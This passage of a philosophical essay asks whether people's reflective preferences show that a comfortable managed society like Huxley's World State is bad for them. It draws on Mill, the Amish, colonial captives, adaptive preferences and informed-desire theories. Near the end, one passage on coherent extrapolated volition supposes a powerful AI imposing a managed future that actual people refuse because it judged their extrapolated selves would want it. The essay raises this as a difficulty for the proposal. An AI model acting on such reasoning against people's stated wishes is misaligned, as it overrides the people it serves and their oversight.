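The number of people who reject the society has risen from 40 to 60, which is now a majority. Of the 30 people who resolved the conflict, 20 sided with the principle. This is evidence that accepting the society conflicted with something those 20 people cared about more, at least at that moment. But it doesn't show that 60% of people reject comfortable futures on reflection, for several reasons.

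The procedure could only raise the rejection rate, because the researcher confronted only people who had accepted the society. Suppose she instead asks the 40 who rejected it about a second principle, that a society should spare people hardship when it can, and 36 endorse it. If 16 of them accept the society once she points out that it does this, rejection falls from 40% to 24%. Rejection among the same 100 people would therefore be 60% or 24%, depending on which principle she picked. If she used both, and neither confrontation affected the other, 40 + 20 − 16 = 44 people would reject the society, close to the original 40.

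She also needs to know how many people would change their answer to fit any rule. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people changed their choices in 20% of conflicts with rules that made no sense. If the same rate applied here, 9 of the 45 would have switched whatever the principle said, leaving 11 who switched because of this principle. Rejection would then be 51. This correction is rough, because people who accept senseless rules are unusual. A reversed principle, such as "other people should decide how I live", would give her a direct comparison. So would letting the other 55 people revise their answers.

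The answers may not conflict. Someone can believe that people should choose their own lives and consistently choose a life in which managers handle the details, much as a person might freely join a monastery. This differs from picking A over B, B over C and C over A, which breaks transitivity whatever the person was thinking. The 15 who changed nothing may have seen that their answers were consistent. The researcher should ask the 45 whether they think their answers conflict before inviting them to revise them, and count only those who say yes.

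To allow for Conlon's findings, another group should reread the principle before being asked a second time about the society, without hearing of any conflict. If rejection rises to 60 in that group too, people were responding to a reminder of freedom rather than to an inconsistency in their own views. Finally, she should ask everyone again after a few weeks, without showing them their earlier answers. People who have worked out what they think should give roughly the same answer then, but those who were defending an answer the screen showed as theirs might not.

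## Asking people who have lived both ways

All 100 people in that example are judging a society they have only read about. Someone who had lived in both a comfortable managed society and a freer, harder one could compare them from experience, including details that descriptions leave out. Nobody has lived in anything like the World State, but some people have moved between very different ways of life. One philosophical tradition holds that their preferences determine which life is better.

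### Mill's test

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this view in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Critics had called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill, a hedonist, replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he argued, we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable. He applied the same rule to whole ways of life.

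The judges have to meet four conditions:

- They know both pleasures, or both lives, from experience.
- They are equally able to appreciate and enjoy both.
- They set aside consequences and any feeling that they have a moral duty to prefer one.
- They are in the habit of observing themselves.

If judges who have experienced both pleasures disagree, Mill treats the majority's view as final. He sets a stricter standard for saying that one pleasure is so much higher in quality that quantity hardly matters. The judges must prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and must refuse to trade it for any amount of the other pleasure they could enjoy.

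Mill was certain that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if she believed the fool was more satisfied with his life. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question. He also distinguished happiness from contentment. A creature with few capacities is easy to satisfy completely, but that doesn't make it happier than one that wants more. By this reasoning, the citizens of the World State in *Brave New World* are contented because the state has made them easy to please, but less happy than they could have been.

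But these examples fail Mill's test, which requires experience of both lives. No one has been a pig, and Socrates had no adult experience of being a fool. A clever woman who refuses to become a fool is judging a life she hasn't lived, and she may just want to keep what she has, like the electricity customers who preferred whichever service they were used to. Mill attributes her refusal mainly to a sense of dignity, which is plausible, but that sense of dignity is part of the life she already leads.

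Disagreement among people who have lived both ways is a more serious problem than Mill allows. If 95 out of 100 prefer the demanding life, it is hard to explain this as a matter of taste. But if only 55 do, the natural conclusion is that different lives suit different people, and the other 45 have little reason to think they are wrong about what is good for them.

Learning to enjoy one way of life may also leave people unable to enjoy the other. Mill accepts this in one direction. The capacity for nobler feelings, he writes, is "a very tender plant", and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company don't exercise it. He uses this to explain why many people who start out full of enthusiasm end up idle. They lost the ability to enjoy higher pleasures before they gave them up. But the reverse can also happen. A woman who has spent years learning to read closely may be unable to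 enjoy an undemanding series because she keeps noticing the dialogue. If so, she no longer knows what the series is like for somebody who loves it.

Mill doubts whether anyone who could still enjoy both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". If he treats a preference for comfort as a sign of lost capacity, no result could count against his claim. Suppose 100 people have tried both lives, and 55 prefer the comfortable one. A follower of Mill disqualifies 40 of the 55 because they can no longer concentrate on anything difficult, so the demanding life wins 45 to 15. But a defender of comfort could instead disqualify 30 of the other 45 because they have become too restless to relax, and comfort would win 55 to 15. To make the test fair, researchers would have to check each person's capacities before asking which life they prefer, and apply the same standard to both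 sides.

The two debaters in Huxley's *Brave New World* have each seen something of both lives, but neither would qualify as one of Mill's judges. As a young man, Mustapha Mond had to choose between exile on an island, where he could have kept doing real science, and training to become a Controller. He chose to train, and he describes this as a service to other people's happiness, but Mill's judges are supposed to ignore duty. The Savage was an outcast in his village and finds London's amusements revolting, so he isn't equally able to enjoy both societies, and may not be able to enjoy either.

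### What people never find out

Some experience is still better than none. In Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham*, a character is sure he dislikes a dish he has never eaten, and the remedy is to try it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, quote the book and then test how much people leave untried. They gave 646 workers on Mechanical Turk a budget to spend on bread and imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. A unit of bread always earned 65 points, which the researchers converted into money. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants started with only a rough guess at it and learned the true value by buying one unit.

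Participants tried most of the fruits, but they tried fewer new ones as time went on. Their beliefs also became too pessimistic. Suppose a participant guesses that a fruit is worth 75 points when it is worth 55. She buys it, is disappointed and corrects her belief. But if she guesses 55 for a fruit worth 75, she sticks to bread and never discovers her mistake. Her choices eventually become stable, so an observer might conclude that she knows what she likes, but she goes on losing money.

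People may be wrong about comfort or difficulty in the same way if they have never experienced it. But Delaney and colleagues fixed the value of every fruit in advance, so trying one revealed a participant's tastes without changing them. Ten years in a different society would probably both reveal a person's tastes and change them.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, come closest to being a population that decides together how much modern technology to accept. Their congregations, of about 20 to 40 households each, agree on rules for their members. The Amish reject car ownership, higher education and the internet, according to *Population Growth*, a page from the Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College. Each Amish child decides as a young adult whether to be baptised and join the church.

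On average, at least 85% of people raised Amish choose to remain Amish, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Because Amish families are also large, the population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,000 in 2026.

Greksa (2002) observes that Amish adults have to decide consciously and in public whether to join the church, with a reasonable understanding of what will follow. Few other people ever make an explicit decision about their whole way of life. In the Geauga settlement in Ohio, which Greksa studied, the share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30% of those born in 1928 to 5% of those born in 1967, even though life outside presumably became more comfortable over those decades. Most of the settlement's men also went from farming to working for wages, which didn't increase departures there but did in the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania.

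A rate that can fall by five sixths in one settlement must depend on more than whether Amish life is good. Schooling is one influence. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, the Amish are exempt from the requirement to stay in school until age sixteen. Most leave at about fourteen, so a twenty-year-old Amish woman who wants to be an engineer is years behind other applicants. The United States Supreme Court upheld the exemption in 1972. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should also find out what the children wanted.

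A young man who refuses baptism also gives up daily life with nearly everyone he knows, and if he leaves after baptism, members may shun him. In an interview published by Penn State, the researcher Cory Anderson says that even people who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations, which suggests that they miss the company more than the rules. Those who stay may be choosing their families and their faith, and accepting the buggy because it comes with them. They may not even be giving up comfort overall. Amish life takes more physical effort, but a farmer whose barn burns down can expect his neighbours to rebuild it, so he may have less to worry about.

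Hardly any outsiders join the Amish, only 154 in the past 70 or 80 years according to the same interview. That may be an undercount, since converts weren't the main subject of the research, and Amish America's *Study* points out that the paper mainly covers 2002 to 2011. But the Amish numbered roughly 250,000 in 2010, so even several times as many converts would be a tiny share of them.

Amish life looks very attractive if judged by retention and very unattractive if judged by the number of converts. Upbringing and attachment explain both figures, because most people stay where they grew up. A panel of people who had lived as adults in both worlds would not solve the problem. It would consist of thousands who had left the Amish, a few hundred converts at most, and some who had tried the outside world and gone back. It might well vote for modern life, but only because people who were happy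 with Amish life had never left and so couldn't serve on it.

### Captives who stayed

People who move between societies usually choose to, so they tend to be people who were unhappy where they started. This doesn't apply to war captives, who are moved by force. In colonial North America, Native Americans captured many settlers and lived with them for months or years. They sometimes adopted the captives, some of whom refused to go home.

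*Letter from Benjamin Franklin to Peter Collinson* (1753) says that settlers captured young by Native Americans usually went back to them. Friends ransomed the captives and treated them with great tenderness, but they soon became disgusted with English life and escaped back to the woods. Franklin had heard of one man who came home to a good estate, found it a nuisance to look after, and gave it to his younger brother, keeping only a gun and a coat. Franklin adds that Native American children who grew up among the English also left for good after a single visit to their relatives.

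Franklin thought such stories showed "the proneness of human Nature to a life of ease", though people often tell them to show that freedom is better than comfort. He reasoned that hunting and fishing hardly counted as labour when game was so plentiful, while English life took endless care and pains. On his account, the captives chose comfort over wealth and learning. He wasn't a neutral witness, since he spends much of the letter arguing that supporting the poor makes them idle.

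If people from both sides preferred the same life, as he claims, upbringing couldn't explain the preference. But the pattern largely disappeared when Vaughan and Richter counted cases in *Crossing the Cultural Divide* (1980). They traced 1,641 New Englanders captured by Native Americans or the French between 1675 and 1763. At most 52 of them, or 3.2%, stayed with Native Americans, while at least 202 stayed with the French in Canada. Vaughan and Richter also think New England's colonists probably won more converts from Native American societies than they lost to them.

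The 3.2% figure understates the appeal of Native American life, because many of the captives died, went to French prisons or moved on to French households. Of those known to have spent the last part of their captivity with Native Americans, about 6% definitely stayed, or around 13% if doubtful cases are included. Of those who ended up in French society, outside the prisons, 45% stayed. Joining the French meant changing church and language, but it was a much smaller change than joining a Native American community.

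Age made a great difference:

| Age when captured | Stayed with the French or Native Americans |
|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | about 18% |
| 7 to 15 | almost 40% |
| 16 and over | under 4% |

Among girls aged 7 to 15, almost 54% stayed. The adults knew English life best and had the firmest basis for comparison, and they nearly all went home if they could. But they also had spouses and property to go back to, and the authorities exchanged or ransomed almost 40% of them, often soldiers, who may have had no chance to stay. The older children had spent years in both societies by the time they chose, but they had done much of their growing up in the second one. (If upbringing were the only influence, the youngest should have stayed most often. They didn't, though more than a fifth of them vanish from the records, and some of those may have stayed.)

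These figures cover only New England. In *The White Indians of Colonial America* (1975), the historian James Axtell also drew on other colonies to ask why captives stayed. He found that their captors treated them as equals almost from the start, sharing food equally on the march even when it was scarce and giving the children soft moccasins. Vaughan and Richter object that he explains the preference without testing how common it was. Both could be right, since few captives may have stayed, and those who did may have stayed because a family had taken them in. In that case their choice is evidence of how much people value belonging, and shows little about how much they value ease or freedom.

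### A year in the future

A better experiment would choose people at random, let them live in the new society as adults, and bring them home before asking their opinion. The forecaster Matthew Barnett described something close to this in *Will Earth be a utopia for humans in the year 2100?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He imagines offering 10,000 random adults from 2023 a visit to the society of 2100 and asking them to stay for a year. They fill in an anonymous survey after they return. Earth counts as a utopia only if at least four fifths of those who answer agree that the society had all of nine features.

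Several of the nine features describe a very comfortable life. Disease and extreme involuntary suffering are rare or absent, nearly everyone is satisfied, nobody has to toil for the essentials, and a safety net protects people who make bad choices. Inhabitants can have extraordinary experiences without becoming addicted to them, and can safely reshape their own minds. Other features protect freedom. Visitors and inhabitants can travel, meet in private and get honest answers, and people may debate anything, including whether the society has fundamentally failed.

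Visitors to the World State in *Brave New World* would probably report that nearly everybody felt satisfied and useful, but it would fail Manifold's test because they would also notice the locked-up books. The test is therefore much stricter than one that only counts satisfied inhabitants. If visitors judged each feature independently, between 97% and 98% of them would have to find each one for four fifths to find all nine (0.975⁹ ≈ 0.80). Barnett relaxes the test a little by telling visitors to interpret the features charitably and ignore rare exceptions.

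But nobody asks the visitors whether they approve of the society or would like to live there. A visitor could confirm all nine features and still prefer to live at home, or love a society that fails the test because its inhabitants can't redesign their minds. Barnett chose the nine features, so the answer depends largely on his values, whereas in Mill's version it would depend on the visitors' preferences. The visit also doesn't have to happen. Whoever settles the question will guess what the visitors would have said, perhaps with the help of simulated people from 2023. The bettors are forecasting that guess when they put the chance of a yes at 26%.

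The survey would be better if it also asked "Would you rather live here?" and if people were sent both ways. Suppose 10,000 inhabitants of 2100 also spend a year in 2023. If most people in both groups prefer 2100, upbringing can't be the whole explanation, and the case for the future is strong. If each group prefers its own time, the survey has mostly measured what people are used to.

### People who are made to like it

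Such an exchange would be a poor test of the World State in *Brave New World*, because its citizens would prefer it whatever they saw. Lenina Crowne, a contented young woman, visits the reservation and after one day there takes enough soma to sleep for eighteen hours. She has seen both ways of life, but her conditioning had settled her opinion before she arrived.

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the standard account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. His mind relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach by changing what he wants, without his noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and from learning through experience. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the missing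 option becomes available. If someone lowers the branch, the fox will probably want the grapes again, whereas a fox who has tasted them and found them sour won't. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if it has shaped those wants to fit what it offers.

The World State's citizens fit this account only loosely. Other people made the Delta hate books for their own purposes, whereas the account describes someone consoling himself for not having them. Elster treats manipulation as a separate process. Manipulation seems worse in one respect, because the Delta's preference serves whoever needs docile workers, while the fox at least benefits from his own. It is also harder to detect, since giving the Delta a library wouldn't revive a wish he never had.

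Adapting isn't always a failure, though. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming, and comes to like it more than she ever liked running, has adapted to her options, but it would be absurd to dismiss her love of swimming. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person herself endorses them. The swimmer does, but someone who saw that she had talked herself out of an ambition for fear of failing might not.

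This works well for the swimmer, who can remember running, but badly for a citizen of the World State, because the people who gave her a taste for soma also taught her the standards by which she endorses it. Bruckner's test needs a person whose standards are at least partly independent of the preference she is judging. The novel has a few such people, including Helmholtz Watson, a successful writer of slogans and feelies who feels that he could write something more important. When Mond exiles him and lets him choose an island, he asks for a bad climate because he thinks wind and storms would help him write. Nearly everyone who remains in the World State endorses life there because the state sends such people away, just as nearly all the Amish who remain are content because those who objected have left.

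The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty that applies even without manipulation. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child and a hypothetical one, becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, all your friends who have become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

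The usual rule for a rational choice is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability, as in the example of the man considering a trial year of comfort. Paul argues that before a transformative experience a person can't fill in the values, because she doesn't know what the outcome will be like for her. Even if she could, she would have two sets. Suppose that a woman is considering a move to a comfortable managed society:

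| | Her present life | The comfortable society |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her tastes now | 10 | 4 |
| Judged by the tastes she would have after ten years there | 3 | 9 |

Someone whose tastes would change if she took up a new way of life may find that she should refuse it by her present tastes but accept it by her later ones. She will probably be glad of whichever life she picks, so her later satisfaction can't show that she chose well. Philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed face the same problem, since gathering the information would change her. Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what they would become.

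Paul's argument has limits. People can know that prison would be bad for them without going there, and a woman can reject the comfortable society because it harms others, without knowing how living there would feel to her. Reports from people like her also have some value. If 90% of those who moved there from similar lives were glad to be there, and 90% of those who later moved back regretted returning, she would learn more from both figures than from the first alone, because the people who were glad to be there might have been just as glad anywhere else.

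The present generation's distaste for the World State is also partly learned. Parents, teachers and novels, including Huxley's, teach people that freedom is precious and that hard work builds character. Hornsey and colleagues found that cultures differ in how much happiness people want for themselves, so upbringing probably affects how a comfortable future sounds. Some of the distaste may also be sour grapes. Nobody alive can have a life without illness, drudgery or worry, and it would be consoling to believe that such a life would be shallow. Elster's test would be to make that life available and see whether the contempt survives. Lottery winners hint at an answer, since they take some of the extra leisure they can afford but mostly carry on working.

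People can be right about things they were brought up to believe, such as that fire is dangerous. It matters more whether someone can learn about the alternatives and change her mind, which is much easier in our society than in the World State. A reader today can study Mond's case for the World State, agree with it and say so in print, while a Delta can't look at a book without panic. The reader can therefore test her dislike of the other society against opposing arguments, and the Delta can't. But she can't test it against experience, because she hasn't lived in the other society either.

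Some of the reader's reasons depend on her upbringing more than others. If she objects that technicians injure Epsilon embryos by starving them of oxygen, the Epsilons' later contentment doesn't undo that injury. But if she says only that a life like Lenina's would feel empty, Lenina can reply that it doesn't feel empty to her, and the reader can't dispute this from experience because she hasn't lived that life.

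## Deciding how much authority reflective preferences have

Lenina Crowne thinks her life is good, and a reader who pities her thinks it isn't. A survey could count how many people share each opinion, but Lenina could fairly ask why the majority's view should matter to her. Suppose that researchers overcame every difficulty and found that most people would reject a comfortable managed future after careful reflection. It would be tempting to conclude that such a future would be worse for them. The argument for this has five steps:

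1. On reflection, most people would prefer not to live in the comfortable future.
2. They would prefer this because it lacks something they value for its own sake, such as freedom or contact with reality.
3. If most people value a thing for its own sake, having it makes a person's life go better.
4. Nothing else in the comfortable future makes up for losing it.
5. So living there would be worse for them.

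Philosophers have mostly argued about this kind of inference in connection with Nozick's experience machine.

### From what people value to what is good for them

As a deduction, the argument fails at the third step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "most people value reality" describes people, while "reality is valuable" implies something about what everyone should value. The first claim doesn't establish the second by itself. Most people value wealth, for example, but a monk who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Adding a premise that connects the two claims makes the argument formally valid, but doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that premise.

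The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. When forty people fall ill after eating at the same restaurant, the best explanation is usually the food, even though something else could have made them ill. Similarly, if people with very different lives all value freedom for its own sake, one explanation is that freedom is good for people and they recognize this.

How much this supports the value of freedom depends on how likely people would be to refuse comfort anyway. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that freedom is good for people in itself. If it is, she thinks there is an 80% chance that most people would refuse the comfortable future on reflection, and if it isn't, only a 20% chance. On learning that most people do refuse, she should raise her confidence to

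(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

But she may think people's upbringing would lead them to refuse in any case. If she therefore raises the 20% to 60%, her confidence increases only to 57%. Hedonists can thus weaken the argument by showing that people would probably refuse comfort even if hedonism were true.

### Why people might refuse what is good for them

Some reasons for refusing have nothing to do with a person's own good. Hawkins (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that a theory about what is good for people can be true even if they often choose something else. She would refuse Nozick's machine because inside it she would never learn what happened to the people she loves. She thinks such knowledge is usually good for her, but she would want it even if it weren't. Someone might similarly refuse the World State of *Brave New World* because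 she wants to know her country's real history, without supposing that knowing it would make her better off.

Other refusals count against hedonism but not against a broader theory that Hawkins calls experientialism, which holds that only a person's experiences make her life go well or badly. During his last illness, Sigmund Freud chose to endure torment rather than take painkillers that dulled his mind. If that was a good choice for him, pleasure isn't all that matters, but thinking clearly is also an experience. A woman who turns down soma to keep a clear head, or who finds the feelies shallow, may just want better experiences than the World State offers. If so, her refusal isn't evidence that freedom or truth is good for people apart from its effect on their experiences.

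Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, gave hedonists a more ambitious explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the desire for pleasure is central to human motivation and shapes every other desire. People who keep in touch with reality usually end up happier, since someone who is wrong about nearly everything will struggle to keep a job or a friend. They could therefore come to want reality for itself, even when a machine would make them happier. Similarly, a miser first wants money for what it can buy, then comes to want it for itself and won't spend it. The love of freedom might have begun in the same way, because people usually know their own needs better than officials do.

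The encyclopedia replies that this relies on psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately pursue only pleasure. People who knowingly turn down the more pleasant life look like counterexamples, and a hedonist has to assume unconscious desires that nobody has demonstrated to explain them away. The pursuit of pleasure more plausibly explains only some of the refusals.

Explaining where a desire came from also doesn't show that its object is worthless. If it did, the same argument would count against pleasure, since evolution presumably made food and sex pleasant because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. A hedonist can answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that the pain is bad, but many people would say they can tell just as directly that being deceived is bad.

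Sharon Hewitt argued in 2009 that people react to thought experiments before they reflect, and can't see what produces their reactions. Reflecting on a reaction won't necessarily reveal its source. If she is right, even a preference that survives months of reflection may have a source that would discredit it.

In Roger Crisp's version of the thought experiment, two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but in one a person really writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and in the other she only seems to. Most people judge that the real life is better for her. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) reply that the real life does more for the world, so people may be confusing what is morally better with what is better for her.

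That is harder to say about the deceived businessman, an example by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The man is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. Even if his firm does as much for the world as it would if they were sincere, his life still seems to have gone worse than he believes. This example is also imperfect, because the people around him behave badly, and disapproval of them may affect how readers judge his life.

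Something similar could happen to readers of *Brave New World*. Its citizens do useful work, so the reply about contributing to the world hardly applies to them. But readers are angry with the officials who condition babies, and they can easily move from thinking the state has wronged Lenina to thinking her life is bad for her. A hedonist can accept that the state wronged her but deny that her life is bad for her.

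### When preferences make things good

If preferences are what make things good, nobody has to infer value from them. This view is appealing partly because it seems strange to call something good for a person if it could never mean anything to her. Philosophers call this idea the resonance constraint, and Bramble (2016), who defends hedonism, discusses it as one of the main objections hedonists have to answer.

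Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on subjectivist theories, a thing is good for someone because she has the right sort of desire for it. Her actual desires can't all be of the right sort. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart even though the marriage would make her miserable, and a man who has never tasted pineapple may not want any even though he would love it. Subjectivists have therefore mostly turned to idealised preferences, and three versions have been especially influential.

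Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts and some of her desires and aversions fade. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his fear. A Delta who hates books might stop hating them once she had seen many times that no shock follows. But a desire can survive however it began, and Lenina's taste for soma might well do so, since she likes what it actually does.

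Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of herself would want her to want. This ideal adviser chooses for the person as she is, so the person's good can differ from what the adviser would want for herself. A fully informed woman wouldn't want to read a detective novel, because she would already know who did it, but she could still want her uninformed self to enjoy it.

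The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted public policy to satisfy true preferences, except for antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

On theories like these, a majority's preferences don't determine what is good for anyone else. If 70 people in 100 would reject a comfortable society when fully informed and 30 would accept it, then that society would be worse for the 70 and better for the 30. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these theories also imply that the minority who want to enter Nozick's machine would have better lives inside it. People's preferences therefore can't support the view that the machine is bad for everybody.

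A person's informed preferences can also concern other people's good. Fanciullo observes in *On Sense and Preference* that a perfectly rational man may prefer to suffer some harm to spare somebody else from it, and that he can end up worse off when he gets what he prefers. Subjectivists need to say which informed preferences bear on a person's own good, and Sobel admits that this has proved difficult.

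### Whether one mind can compare very different lives

An ideal adviser has to know what it would be like to live each possible life. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described this as "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". In the 1990s, Sobel, Connie Rosati and others doubted that anyone could make such a forecast. In Sobel's example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses she might have had would need to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which she can do only once.

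This difficulty is especially serious for the World State, because ignorance is part of its citizens' experience. Lenina doesn't miss *Othello* because she has never heard of it. An adviser who loves the play can know this, but she can't feel Lenina's contentment while remembering what Lenina lacks. The adviser could lose her memory, live as Lenina for a year and then regain it. But she would then have two sets of tastes, which is the problem L. A. Paul raised about transformative experiences. It also isn't obvious why someone who had lived many lives should have authority over a person who will live only one.

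Subjectivists can reply by requiring less than complete information. Sobel notes that David Lewis, in a similar theory, required only accurate imagination, and that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs. Many comparisons don't need a perfect forecast. A woman can be confident that life as an Epsilon would be worse for her without having lived it. Choosing between a comfortable life and a slightly freer, harder one is more difficult, because the choice depends on details that a rough forecast leaves out. Sobel thinks informed-desire theories remain the most plausible account available, though he doesn't claim to have answered this objection.

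### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If my watch is unreliable, it makes sense to change the battery, because there is a correct time and I want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever my watch showed, I would have no reason to change it. Subjectivists deny that what is good for a person is independent of her desires, so Enoch asks why they want to improve those desires. They have a natural reason to defer to actual desires, but this gives absurd results, such as recommending the doomed marriage. Idealised desires give better results, but Enoch thinks that is the only reason subjectivists have adopted them.

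Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour she likes best, someone might rinse her mouth between samples, vary the order and taste each one when equally hungry. These precautions make sure that she responds to the taste of the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier, and they don't presuppose a right answer independent of what she likes. Similarly, a person who wants to marry her sweetheart because she falsely imagines a happy marriage doesn't want the marriage as it would actually be. Information makes her desire a response to what the marriage would be like, so a subjectivist has a reason to ask for it. Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted the full-information requirement to get convenient answers, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

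This seems a good defence of requiring information, but it doesn't clearly support all the other conditions philosophers have included in the ideal. Richard Arneson's 1989 definition, which appears in Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, also requires a calm mood, but calm people may not see their options more accurately than excited people do. Harsanyi excluded sadistic preferences on moral grounds, not because sadists misunderstand suffering, so his theory doesn't derive everything from what people want.

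The defence also creates a problem for critics of the World State. If the purpose of idealising is only to give people an accurate view of their options, Lenina's informed preferences count even though the state shaped them. She might learn exactly what a freer life would be like and still want her own. A subjectivist who says she should first be free of her conditioning needs a further reason, and Enoch objects to reasons like "otherwise we get the wrong answer".

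### Different ideals, different answers

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, is broadly sympathetic to subjectivism but doubts that idealising leads to a single answer. A novel could contain no false statements or logical errors and still regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist might learn that it would do the same to her. It isn't clear whether a fully informed version of her would have read it. A version who has read it will say that it opened her eyes, while one who hasn't may say that it brainwashes people.

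In another of his examples, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss usually come to think that nothing else is as good. If full information includes trying the machine, a fully informed person would probably choose it. If the machine distorts her judgement, she should stay out, but then she will lack first-hand knowledge of one of her options. The facts about the machine don't settle whether using it teaches her something or damages her.

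People can be uncertain or mistaken about how to idealise themselves, so letting each person decide for herself has problems, even if it seems fair. Asking what method she would choose under ideal conditions is circular, because someone still has to say which conditions are ideal. Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. The order in which a person learns things might also affect her final preferences, even if she eventually learns everything.

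He considers two replies. Perhaps all the reasonable methods would lead to the same place if people continued for long enough, though nobody knows whether they would. Or perhaps some disagreement is tolerable. A cautious subjectivist could then adopt this rule:

x is better for her than y if she would prefer x to y under every reasonable way of idealising her

Under the rule, depriving embryos of oxygen would probably count as wrong, since hardly any informed version of a person would choose that for herself. The rule might not rank a life with a mild mood drug against one without it. It can rank fewer lives as we allow more ways of idealising people.

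Carlsmith concludes that a person can't leave all her choices to a hypothetical self. Even if she knows what she would want under various conditions, she still has to decide how to respond to that fact. Someone considering a comfortable future could therefore take a good forecast of her reflective preference into account without having to follow it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this approach to AI in 2004, proposing that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. Its designers would still have to decide what counts as extrapolation, so Carlsmith's examples are a problem for the proposal. If the AI calculated that better-informed people would welcome a comfortable managed future, it might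 have grounds for creating one while actual people still refused it, unless their extrapolated selves also objected to having it imposed.

### Doubts about the rational self

Some economists think people may have no true preferences for idealisation to uncover. In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised other economists for picturing each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal what the person truly prefers. They argued that psychology gives no support for such an agent. Suppose a man takes cake when a cafeteria displays cake first and fruit when it displays fruit first. He needn't be misinformed about either, and someone with perfect memory, attention and self-control might also want whatever looked most tempting at the time. So the man may have made no error, and he may have no true preference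 between cake and fruit.

If people's views on a comfortable future are like this, researchers who keep improving their procedures are looking for something that doesn't exist. The large effects of wording and reminders are consistent with this possibility. But it probably isn't true of every preference, because many people who saw that their choices were circular corrected them.

Sugden argues that economists should try to give people opportunities rather than satisfy their preferences. In Fanciullo's summary, he holds that people should have as much opportunity as possible to make whatever voluntary transactions they might want. The World State does badly by this standard. Its ban on Shakespeare counts against it even though few citizens would read him. A society with the same comforts, open libraries and a right to leave would do much better.

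Fanciullo objects that opportunities are valuable only for what people do with them. If a person had every opportunity but slept through her whole life, it would be implausible to say that her life had gone as well as the life of someone who used them. Sugden could reply that he is advising economists on what to offer people, not assessing how well their lives have gone. That would answer the objection, but managers could still exploit his standard. Mustapha Mond could unlock every library in London, confident that no Delta would go near one. The Deltas would gain an opportunity that their conditioning had made worthless to them.

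The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences more seriously than Sugden, but only as evidence. He doesn't think that satisfying a preference is what makes a life go better. On his account, as Fanciullo describes it, a person's choices are good evidence of what benefits her if they meet three conditions:

- She is adequately informed about her options.
- She judges them well.
- She chooses on the basis of her own interests.

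Economists can use everyday knowledge about well-being to tell whether people meet these conditions, for example, that good friends and adequate food usually make life better.

A poll about *Brave New World* is weak evidence about welfare under Hausman's conditions. Respondents know little about daily life there, and many would refuse to live there because they object to castes for the Epsilons' sake, even if they expected to be comfortable Alphas themselves. Answers to a question about a mild mood drug that affects only its user would come closer to meeting the conditions, especially if they came from respondents who had tried it.

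The word "prefer" is also ambiguous. In one of Hausman's examples, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We could say that she would prefer wine, but also that, all things considered, she prefers water. Fanciullo explains this by distinguishing what genuinely attracts a person from what she is merely disposed to do, such as going to the dentist. He thinks only genuine attraction is closely connected with her welfare. When survey respondents say they would prefer the freer society, researchers should ask whether it attracts them or whether they would choose it for other reasons, as Jill chooses water.

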